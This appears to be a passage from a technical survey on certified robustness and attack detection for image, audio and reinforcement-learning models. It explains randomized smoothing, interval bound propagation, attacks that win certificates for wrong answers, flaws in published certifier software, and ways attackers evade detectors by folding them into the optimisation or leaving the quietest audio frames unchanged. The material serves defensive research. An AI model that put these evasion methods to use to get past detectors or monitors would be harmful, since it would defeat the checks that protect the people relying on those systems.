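An ℓ2 norm of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one value by the whole brightness range, 100 values by 25 steps each or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An attacker who changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture equally can change each by about two thirds of a step. Progress since 2019 has been modest at small radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 51.6% at a radius of 0.5 for a much larger network, a vision transformer whose input pictures first pass through a denoising program.

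A defender has to estimate pA and pB from a limited number of copies, and so uses a lower bound for pA that has only a small chance of being too high. If 900 out of 1,000 copies get the label "cat" and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. With 100,000 copies and the same share labeled "cat", the radius would be about 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius could not exceed about 3.8 times σ.

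### What the radius leaves out

R depends on σ, pA and pB, but not on the correct label. If the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a cat image as "dog", the answer "dog" gets a radius of 0.64, the same radius "cat" would have had if 90% of the copies had been labeled "cat".

A certificate can cover a wrong answer, but definitions in research papers can hide this. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines an input's radius as the distance to the nearest input that the classifier does not give the original's true label, so a wrong answer has a radius of 0. This is reasonable for tests, where researchers know the labels and can count only the pictures that are both correctly classified and certified. A deployed classifier has to calculate the radius from its own most common answer because the true label isn't available.

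The radius also excludes many changes that people would barely notice. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Brightening each by 3 steps out of 255 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of (3/255) × √3,072, or about 0.65, which is just outside the radius of 0.64. The guarantee no longer applies, but the classifier may still be right. In the worst case allowed by the proof, the share of "cat" answers would fall to about 49%. A real classifier would probably still label close to 90% of the copies "cat", because brightening a picture slightly rarely makes a cat look like a dog. An attacker has to find a change that is outside the radius and also fools the classifier.

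In larger pictures, a given radius allows even less change per value. At 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every value by one step gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise, so a defender can use a higher σ and certify a larger radius. This only partly helps, because small shifts, warps and colour changes can have ℓ2 norms much larger than even that radius.

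### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) produces certificates for an ℓ∞ limit. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of each activation, layer by layer, up to the scores for the possible answers. If no combination of values in the final ranges gives another answer a higher score than the top one, IBP issues a certificate.

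Suppose a picture has two values, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, and each can change by at most 0.1. Then x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and y between 0.1 and 0.3. A network calculates a = 2x + y and b = x + 2y, and answers "cat" if a is greater than b. The range of a is 0.9 to 1.5 and the range of b is 0.6 to 1.2. Because these ranges overlap, interval bound propagation (IBP) does not certify "cat". But a − b equals x − y, which is always at least 0.1, so no permitted change can alter the answer. IBP fails to certify it because the method treats a and b as if they could vary independently.

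This makes IBP conservative. Its certificates are correct, but it fails to certify some robust inputs. Defenders reduce the problem by rewarding narrow ranges during training. A certificate usually takes one pass through the network instead of thousands, but the method needs a lot of memory and works only with some kinds of network.

### The Shadow Attack

Since neither method checks whether an answer is correct, an attacker can try to obtain a certificate for a wrong one. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with the Shadow Attack, which has no ℓp limit. It looks for a perturbation that maximises

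−L(wrong answer) − λc C(δ) − λtv TV(δ) − λs Dissim(δ).

The loss L is low when the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer. The other terms are penalties that discourage visible changes, and each λ sets the strength of a penalty:

- TV, the total variation, measures how much the perturbation differs between neighbouring pixels. A low value means a smooth perturbation.
- C measures the average size of the change in each colour channel (red, green and blue).
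- Dissim measures how much the perturbation differs between the colour channels. A low value means that pixels become lighter or darker without changing colour much.

In a row of four pixels, changes of 20, 20, 20 and 20 steps have the same ℓp norms as changes of 20, −20, 20 and −20. The absolute differences between neighbours add up to 0 in the first case and 120 in the second, so the TV penalty strongly favours the uniform change. It would also permit a uniform change of 100 steps, so the attack needs C as well.

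An attacker gets a large radius from randomized smoothing only if the base classifier gives nearly all the noisy copies the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies and improved the perturbation over 300 steps. They tested one version that added the same grey pattern to all three colour channels and another that could change each channel separately. When the smoothed classifier gave an answer, the grey version succeeded 98.5% of the time and the colour version always succeeded. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a "hook".

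The table compares the average certified radius of natural pictures with that of attacked pictures, for which the classifier's answer was wrong.

| Pictures | σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
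| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet they had clearly smaller radii at noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0. The ImageNet results contradict the paper's text, which reports larger average radii for the various models and noise levels. One possible reason for the smaller radii is that Ghiasi and colleagues tried only about ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, to save computing time. A full search might have found wrong labels with larger radii.

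The difference matters to a defender who hopes to recognise attacks by their small radii. Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the defender accepts only answers with a radius of at least 0.5. If the radii were normally distributed with the averages and spreads in the paper, this rule would reject about 55% of natural CIFAR-10 pictures but only 14% of attacked ones, so it would do more harm than good. On ImageNet it would help, rejecting 74% of attacked pictures and 31% of natural ones, but about a quarter of the attacks would still pass.

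None of this contradicts the theorem, which sets a minimum size for the attack. Suppose the original is certified as "cat" with a radius of 0.47 and the attacked picture as "dog" with a radius of 0.65, meaning that every picture within that distance gets the same answer. The two regions cannot overlap, so the pictures must be at least 1.12 apart. On CIFAR-10, that is an average change of about 5 steps per value. With the ImageNet averages for the same noise level, 0.61 and 0.38, the minimum is 0.99, or about two thirds of a step per value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The actual changes may be much larger, but the certificates alone do not guarantee that they will be visible.

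Ghiasi and colleagues say the attacked pictures look natural and the changes are often less noticeable than those made by ordinary attacks. They support this with sample pictures and don't report a test with people, so the evidence for the radii is stronger than the evidence that the changes are hard to notice.

Adversarial training of the base classifier did not solve the problem. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way at a noise level of 0.5, the average radius was 0.60 for natural pictures and 0.65 for attacked pictures.

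### Wrong answers with IBP certificates

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a training method based on IBP that they considered the best certified defence for ℓ∞ limits at the time. IBP training uses a loss that rewards narrow ranges, so they added the same loss to their penalties to search for wrong answers with certificates. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

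| ℓ∞ limit | Networks | Natural pictures: correct and certified | Attacked pictures: wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

On average, attacked pictures got a certificate for a wrong answer slightly more often than natural pictures got one for the correct answer. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 15% at a limit of 2/255, which contradicts its table. At 8/255, both the text and the table show that attacked pictures got certificates more often than natural ones.

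Attacks that aimed only for a wrong answer, ignoring the certificate, failed to produce a certified wrong answer roughly 50% more often than attacks that took the certificate into account. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the certifier works, even though that knowledge cannot invalidate the proof.

### Using certificates to search for smaller changes

An attacker can also use a certificate to avoid searching within the certified radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Et Tu Certifications* with their Certification Aware Attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a certified classifier give another answer.

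Suppose the original picture has a certified radius of 0.6. No smaller change can alter the answer, so the attacker skips those and moves the picture by, say, 0.9 in the direction that most reduces the top answer's lead. If the answer stays the same, the attacker uses the certificate at the new point to choose the next jump. If the answer changes and the wrong answer has a radius of 0.2, the attacker can move the picture 0.18 back towards the original, knowing that the answer will stay wrong. This reduces the change to 0.72. If the wrong answer has a radius of 0.05 there, the attacker can move back another 0.045 and reach 0.675. The original certificate shows that no successful change can be smaller than 0.6, so the attacker can reduce the change by at most another 0.075.

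The final picture must still have a radius above zero, because a defender might inspect an answer that has no certificate. Cullen and colleagues report that their attack produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median change was more than 10% smaller. The other attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini and Wagner's attack, AutoAttack and DeepFool, which don't use certificates and were aimed at the same smoothed classifiers. It isn't clear how the team calculated the 74%, but the detailed results also favour their attack. The last column of the table shows how often the new attack made the smallest change of any attack, among pictures it could attack successfully.

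| Pictures | σ | Success, new attack | Success, PGD | Median ℓ2, new attack | Median ℓ2, PGD | New attack smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 73% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 84% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 63% |

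The text gives 54% instead of 63% for the last entry. The biggest reductions are on ImageNet, but the new attack failed much more often there. Each median covers only successful attacks, so PGD's median includes harder pictures on which the new attack failed. Comparing each change with the picture's certified radius partly corrects for this. On ImageNet at a noise level of 1.0, the new attack's typical change was 157% larger than the radius and PGD's was 188% larger, a much smaller difference than the medians suggest.

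The success rates on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal, so the comparison is fairer. At a noise level of 0.5, the median change fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Spread over the whole picture, that is a drop from about 4.2 steps per value to 3.8, a difference few people would notice. The time saved is more impressive, since the new attack took about 5 seconds per picture on ImageNet and PGD took about 50. Cullen and colleagues also report an advantage over PGD on a small digit classifier certified with IBP, though they did not fully explore the settings of either attack.

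They conclude that defenders should keep certificates confidential. Defenders should also withhold the share of noisy copies assigned to each label, because anyone who knows these shares and σ can calculate the radius. The attack still did better than its rivals when the attacker had only an estimate of σ.

Keeping certificates secret has limited value under the paper's assumptions. The attacker can calculate how changes to the picture affect the shares, and someone with that much access can usually run the certifier too. Secrecy makes more sense against an outsider who sees only the model's answers and would have to spend time and money building a similar model first.

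### What a defender learns from a certificate

Four of the five researchers behind that attack later made a broader case against relying on certificates. In *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), they argue that a certificate cannot show whether someone has attacked the input. It guarantees that the model's answer stays the same within a certain distance of the input, but that answer may already be wrong. If so, the nearest different answer may be the correct one, and the certificate would guarantee that small changes won't restore it.

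A classifier that ignores its input can still receive valid certificates. If it gives one fixed label 75% of the time, and the other 25% is assigned to a single runner-up, then with a noise level of 0.5 the certification formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34. These certificates are useless to anyone who wants to know what a picture shows.

Zargarbashi and colleagues treat a certificate as a rule for deciding whether to trust an answer under a stated threat model, rather than as a way to detect attacks. If any attack stayed within the certified radius, it did not change the answer, so the defender doesn't need to know whether one took place.

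Cullen and colleagues agree that the answer stays the same if the defender knows that every attacker stays within the certified distance, but they object that the defender of a deployed system rarely knows this. The certificate looks the same whether the picture is unaltered, has small changes that had no effect, or was moved beyond the radius by an attacker. Even for an unaltered picture, the original answer may have been wrong. A large radius can also make a classifier miss a real change of class, as happened with the certified digit classifier.

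The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about how safe it is to assume that attackers stay within the limit. That assumption is reasonable in a contest whose organizers check every change against the original, but much less reasonable for a website that accepts files from strangers.

Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can switch norms. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees protection against an ℓ∞ change only up to R/√d, where d is the number of values. For R = 0.64 and d = 3,072, this limit is just under 3 brightness steps, so brightening the small picture by 3 steps took it outside the certified region.

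They consider the possibility that attacked pictures tend to have smaller radii because such pictures are often close to a boundary between answers. They call this a rule of thumb without theoretical support, and it was inconsistent in the Shadow Attack results, holding on ImageNet at the higher noise levels but failing on CIFAR-10. They think the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information for a defender, and that it is a reason to check an answer more carefully.

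The paper also accepts the argument that partial protection is better than none, but warns that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions, so that certificates become "security theater". It offers no study of users to support this claim about how people behave. A defender can avoid the problem by stating the norm, the radius and the assumption about the attacker next to every certified result.

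### Errors in the certifier

The attacks described so far leave every certificate technically correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found faults in published software that made the certificates false.

The software, by Leino and colleagues, uses Lipschitz constants, which are limits on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. It certifies an answer if the top score's lead over every other score is greater than ε × K, where ε is the radius and K is the limit on how fast that lead can change. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1.8 and K is 1.2. At a radius of 1, an attacker can reduce the lead by at most 1.2, so they cannot change the answer to "dog". At a radius of 1.58, the lead could fall by about 1.9, so the software should not certify the answer. If a fault makes K too small, the software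 will certify answers that an attacker can change.

Tobler and colleagues produced this fault with an ordinary digit classifier. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which left the classifier's behavior unchanged but made the program calculate very small constants. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had called robust, so the true figure was at most about 13%. Someone could exploit this by publishing a model online with a false claim of robustness that the buyer's own certifier would confirm.

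Another fault was that the program certified the answer at any radius if all the scores were equal, although the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker with full access to the network can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this attack worked on their classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. Rounding errors caused a further problem because they could reduce the constants for networks with very small weights to exactly zero.

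The method for calculating the constants was also unsound in principle. It starts with a guess and approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the value from above and used exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. They wrote the new certifier in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification.

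The checked code certified almost as many answers as the original software in these tests. For a digit classifier at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of answers, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks changed the answers for about 2.5% of digits, so the true share of robust answers was at most 1.72 percentage points above the share the checked code certified. Certifying an answer took about 8 milliseconds once the constants were ready.

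The main drawback is that the certifier handles only simple, fully connected networks without bias terms, and some rounding issues remain. On CIFAR-10, calculating good constants took hours, and 35.95% of images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.141. More advanced networks reach 78.1% at that radius, but nobody has verified their certifiers' code. A defender must therefore choose between a more accurate network and stronger evidence that its certificates are correct.

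Randomized smoothing has a different weak point, because its proof assumes that the noise is truly random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attackers who tamper with the random number generator. They can make certified radii too large, which gives a false sense of security, or too small, which forces the defender to process more noisy copies of an input. A normal certification can need about 100,000 copies, so the extra work could overload a service.

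### Cheaper guarantees that hold on average

Because certificates take so much computation, some researchers accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the computation with a simple test, which they call a proxy. The test adds noise to the input picture once and approves the network's answer if its confidence is above a threshold. The defender sets this threshold in advance using a few hundred unlabelled pictures, for which the program also calculates the full certificates.

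A false approval occurs when an attacker changes the answer by altering the picture within the radius and the proxy still approves it. The threshold keeps the average rate of false approvals at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee covers the average over future pictures, unlike an ordinary certificate, which covers each picture separately.

The table compares the proxy with randomized smoothing on ImageNet, with a noise level of 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies for the full certificate.

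| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing: certified | Smoothing: correct and certified | Proxy: approved | Proxy: correct and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70% | 56% | 56% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 54% | 46% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 55% | 48% | 29% | 28% |

The test needs one pass through the network instead of 1,950. The classifier still needs 50 passes to choose its answer, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. The proxy works best at small radii and loses nearly half the approvals at 0.5. A defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an answer. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved 72% of answers with an average of 829 passes.

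The method also works for text. For a classifier that sorts news stories by topic, the full certificate covered 89% of texts and the proxy covered 71% when the attacker could insert one word or part of a word. With five insertions, the figures were 15% and 4.5%.

An average guarantee is less useful against an attacker who can choose which pictures to alter. If a test has 1,000 pictures in ten equal classes, a 5% rate allows 50 false approvals. All 50 could fall in one class of 100 pictures, and the rate for that class would be 50%. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed the limit for some classes, and they assume that attackers do not control which originals arrive.

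The bound applies to a single submission, and the proxy uses fresh noise each time, so an attacker could also benefit from resubmitting the same picture. An altered picture with a 10% chance of approval would have an 88% chance of being approved at least once in 20 submissions. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for work that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

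## Detectors with a fixed alarm threshold

A defender who cannot guarantee the right answer can reject suspicious inputs. A detector gives each input x' a score, s(x'), and rejects the input if the score is above an alarm threshold, τ. Unlike a limit on distance, this check doesn't need the original input. The score can be anything that tends to be higher for attacked inputs, such as how unusual a network's activations are or how much its output varies under random noise.

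### Missed attacks and false alarms

Suppose the scores of unaltered pictures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of attacked pictures follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84% |

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The detector's d′ is 2 in every row, so the defender needs a better score to reduce both errors at once.

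Attacks are usually rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. If a website receives 100,000 pictures a day and 10 of them are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1% will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) asked researchers to report, at a minimum, how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%.

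Few detectors did well by that standard. One caught 99% of attacks made with older, simple methods. Against the researchers' own stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of unaltered pictures. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.46. If its scores were normally distributed, it would catch only about 19% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### The threshold as one more constraint

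An attacker who knows the detector can add it to the original problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and s(x + δ) ≤ τ.

Carlini and Wagner used two methods to satisfy the new constraint. One treats the alarm as an extra answer the classifier could give. The alarm's score is (D + 1) × M, where M is the classifier's highest score for any ordinary answer and D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector would reject the picture. Suppose "dog" scores 8 and "cat" scores 6. If D is 0.5, "alarm" scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.25, "alarm" scores 6 and "dog" wins. An ordinary attack that aims for "dog" now has to make it score higher than both "cat" and "alarm".

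The other method adds a penalty, max(s(x') − t, 0), where s(x') is the detector's score for the altered picture and t is the alarm threshold. The penalty is zero once the score falls to t. If t is 5, a picture with a score of 8 has a penalty of 3, and one with a score of 4 has none. This method was used against a detector that measures how typical a picture's features are of the class the classifier assigns to it. The attack first fools the classifier and then adjusts the picture until the penalty is zero.

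The attacker sets the target score t at the median score of the training pictures. Any detection threshold τ low enough to catch the attack would also reject about half of all ordinary pictures. An attacker who can get below the median therefore does not need to know τ, so keeping it secret or randomising it gives little protection.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and an attacker with full knowledge could evade all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. The table shows the average ℓ2 size of successful changes for some of the detectors.

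| Detector | Pictures | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detecting network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| How typical the features are | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under random dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Variation under random dropout | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

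Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One looked for unusual values in a picture's less important principal components, which are patterns that vary little across the training set. It worked on handwritten digits because their border pixels are almost always black and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the original and altered pictures did not differ in this way. The detector that measured how typical a picture's features were also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered pictures scored as more typical than their originals.

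The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It runs the network about 30 times, with a random set of activations switched off each time, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner treated the alarm as one more answer the network could give, the detector still caught 60% of their attacks. They then attacked several copies of the network at once, each with different activations switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time.

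They describe the change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 as entirely imperceptible, but they judged this from sample pictures. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 1.1 averages about 5 of 255 brightness steps per color value. Redgrave and Czajka's participants identified more than half of the altered pictures at a limit of 4 steps, although they saw different pictures. The dropout detector may therefore have forced the attacker to make changes that some people would notice.

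Hiding a detector's parameters helped little. The researchers trained one copy of the extra-class detector on half of the digits and used it to attack a second copy trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for networks without a detector.

### The cost of a quieter attack

A detector can still be useful if evading it makes the attack less effective. Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, measured this trade-off for software that recognises people by their voices. An attack called FAKEBOB adds faint noise to an impostor's speech so that the software accepts the impostor as a legitimate user. Its limit, ε, is the most it can change any value in the recorded sound wave.

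The noise is hard to find while someone is speaking, but it stands out in the pauses, especially at high frequencies. Chen's detector divides a recording into overlapping frames of 32 milliseconds, measures the energy above 7 kilohertz in each and uses the lowest value as its score. In one example, the attack raised this score about 250-fold, from 0.0000077 to at least 0.0019.

Chen set the alarm threshold at the average score of 480 unaltered recordings plus three standard deviations. None of the 120 other unaltered recordings caused a false alarm, but the highest score among them, 0.000151, was just below the threshold of 0.000152. With only 120 recordings, the true false alarm rate could be about 2%.

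| Limit (ε) | Attack success without the detector | Attacked recordings the detector missed | Time to make the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 90% | 0% | 31 hours |
| 0.001 | 78% | 0% | 55 hours |
| 0.0005 | 61% | 0.2% | 99 hours |
| 0.00025 | 42% | 93% | 144 hours |

To get most recordings past the detector by reducing the noise, the attacker had to cut ε to an eighth of its usual value. The success rate fell from 90.24% to 42.06%, a loss of 48 percentage points, before counting the few recordings that the detector still caught. The quieter attacks were also fragile: when Chen added a little random noise to each recording, their success fell to 7.35%. (The attacker in that test had not prepared for the added noise.)

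However, an attacker who knows how the detector calculates its score has a much easier option. The score depends only on the quietest frame, so the attacker can leave that frame unchanged and use the full ε everywhere else. The score then stays the same as the original recording's. This attack succeeded 90.66% of the time.

The defender can respond by measuring the second-quietest frame, and the attacker can then leave two frames unchanged. Chen continued this up to 50 frames, each time letting the defender measure the next-quietest frame after those the attacker had left unchanged. The last two columns use thresholds that Chen chose by hand after seeing the results.

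| Frames left unchanged | Attack success | False alarms, usual rule | Missed, usual rule | False alarms, chosen by hand | Missed, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.7% | 0% | – | – |
| 20 | 87% | 2.5% | 60% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 85% | 0% | 100% | 16% | 18% |
| 50 | 77% | 5.8% | 100% | 34% | 32% |

These results favour the defender, who always acts after the attacker, whereas a defender with a fixed detector has to act first. If the detector measures any one of the 20 quietest frames, an attacker who leaves all 20 unchanged will evade it and still succeed 87% of the time, a loss of about 3 points instead of 48. The loss from evading a detector is therefore the loss under whichever method lowers the attacker's success rate least, and that method may not be a smaller perturbation.

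### How a detector yields a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. This result provides a way to check a detector other than testing it against more attacks.

The proof treats the detector and classifier as one system, which either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust for an original picture x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

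- It labels x correctly.
- For every picture within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. To build a classifier that always answers, take the received picture x' and follow these steps:

1. Run the system on x'. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x', search all pictures within ε/2 of x' for one that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.

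Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x'. If the system accepts x', its label is correct, because x' is within ε of x. If the system rejects x', the search will still find a picture the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x'. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most ε/2 from x' and therefore within ε of x, where every label the system gives is correct.

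For example, if a pixel's original value is 120 and ε is 8 steps, the attacker might move the pixel to 124, which the system rejects. The search covers the values from 120 to 128 and might find that the system accepts 128. Since 128 is within 8 steps of 120, its label must be correct.

Engineers use the same principle in error-correcting codes. If valid messages are far enough apart for a receiver to detect a certain number of errors, the receiver can correct about half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

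The search makes this classifier far too slow for practical use. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are about 10^2931 pictures to check. A faster search could miss the required picture, and then the proof would no longer apply.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A defender can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2 of it. The detector also rejects unaltered pictures near a boundary between classes. A certified classifier can do this quickly by rejecting every picture it fails to certify, though this causes some extra false alarms.

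The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third point. The ℓp norms obey it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. The original LPIPS does not obey it either, because it adds up squared differences, but the square-root version used by Laidlaw and colleagues does.

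### Checking strong claims about detectors

Suppose the designers of a detector claim that it handles 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under any change of up to 8/255. If they are right, the proof implies that a slow classifier can reach 90% accuracy under changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best accuracy at that limit without extra training data was about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks from 100%. For instance, rates of 5%, 20% and 19% give a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table shows some of the results.

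| Pictures | Detector's limit | Claimed accuracy | Classifier's limit | Best classifier at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 5/255 | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 13/255 | 5% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. Tramèr calls the implied robustness "far beyond the state-of-the-art", which is fair for most of them, though one implied classifier was only 2 points better than the best existing one. Classifiers have improved since, but they still fall short of the boldest claims. The record classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 had 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy at 10/255 cannot be higher, so it would not reach the 81% in the second row.

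One detector of altered digits had an ℓ2 limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace many digits with different ones without exceeding the limit. The designers had tested the detector against an adaptive attack, but the attack was evidently weak.

The proof does not show that these claims are false, since a slow classifier might be far more robust than a fast one. Tramèr says nobody knows whether this is possible, but he doubts it because training data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, but they do much worse on new ones, and his method uses no additional data.

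Many of the designers could also reply that they tested only a fixed set of attacks and never claimed to withstand every change within ε. That would avoid the contradiction, but their results would then give little evidence of how well the detector works against an attacker who knows it.

Detection can double the distance that a defence covers. Results for certified systems, whose figures are proven, fit this closely. One classifier was certified correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The detector was also fast enough to use.

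### Large changes that leave no statistical trace

Changes of the same size can differ in how easy they are to detect. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies an attacker who sees a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The attacker must move the list by a fixed ℓ2 distance, R, and the defender must decide whether the list was attacked.

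A list of 100 such numbers has an ℓ2 norm of about 10. Suppose R is also 10, so the perturbation has about the same norm as the list. If the attacker chooses the perturbation without looking at the list, the average squared norm rises from 100 to 200. The squared norm of unaltered lists typically varies by only about 14 around 100, so the defender will easily notice the change.

An attacker who looks at the original list first can replace it with a random one that has the same norm and lies at distance 10 from the original. Because the norm is unchanged and the direction is still random, altered lists follow the same distribution as unaltered ones. Smirnov proves that the false alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks then add up to almost 1 for any test, which is no better than guessing. The method fails only if the original norm is below R/2, or 5 in this example, which almost never happens.

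Smirnov also considers an attacker who can raise or lower each number by a fixed amount, a, or leave it alone. For very long lists, there is a sharp limit on the share of numbers the attacker can change without detection. The limit is about 99% if a is 1, 63% if a is 2, and about 27% if a is 3.

This attacker only has to change the data. An attacker who also wants to fool a classifier has fewer options, and the distribution of real pictures is much more complicated than a normal curve. But the result shows that a defender cannot assume some detector can find a change just because the change is large.

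### Limiting KL divergence instead of distance

If what matters is whether altered data look statistically normal, an attacker can set a limit on that directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(q) × ln[P(q) / Q(q)].

Here P(q) is the probability of observing q without an attack, and Q(q) is its probability under attack. The formula averages the logarithm of their ratio over ordinary observations. The result is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

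*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies this to software agents that observe a system and repeatedly choose actions, such as a program that balances a pole. The attacker alters the agent's observations. In an *ε-illusory attack*, the attacker reduces the agent's reward as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence between ordinary and attacked sequences of observations and actions at or below ε. A single observation may change a great deal, because ε does not measure the distance between two inputs. An attack with ε = 0 is a *perfect illusory attack*.

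The simplest example has two states. The system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent chooses the action that suits the state it observes. If the right action gives a reward of 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and a wrong action gives no reward, the average reward without an attack is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

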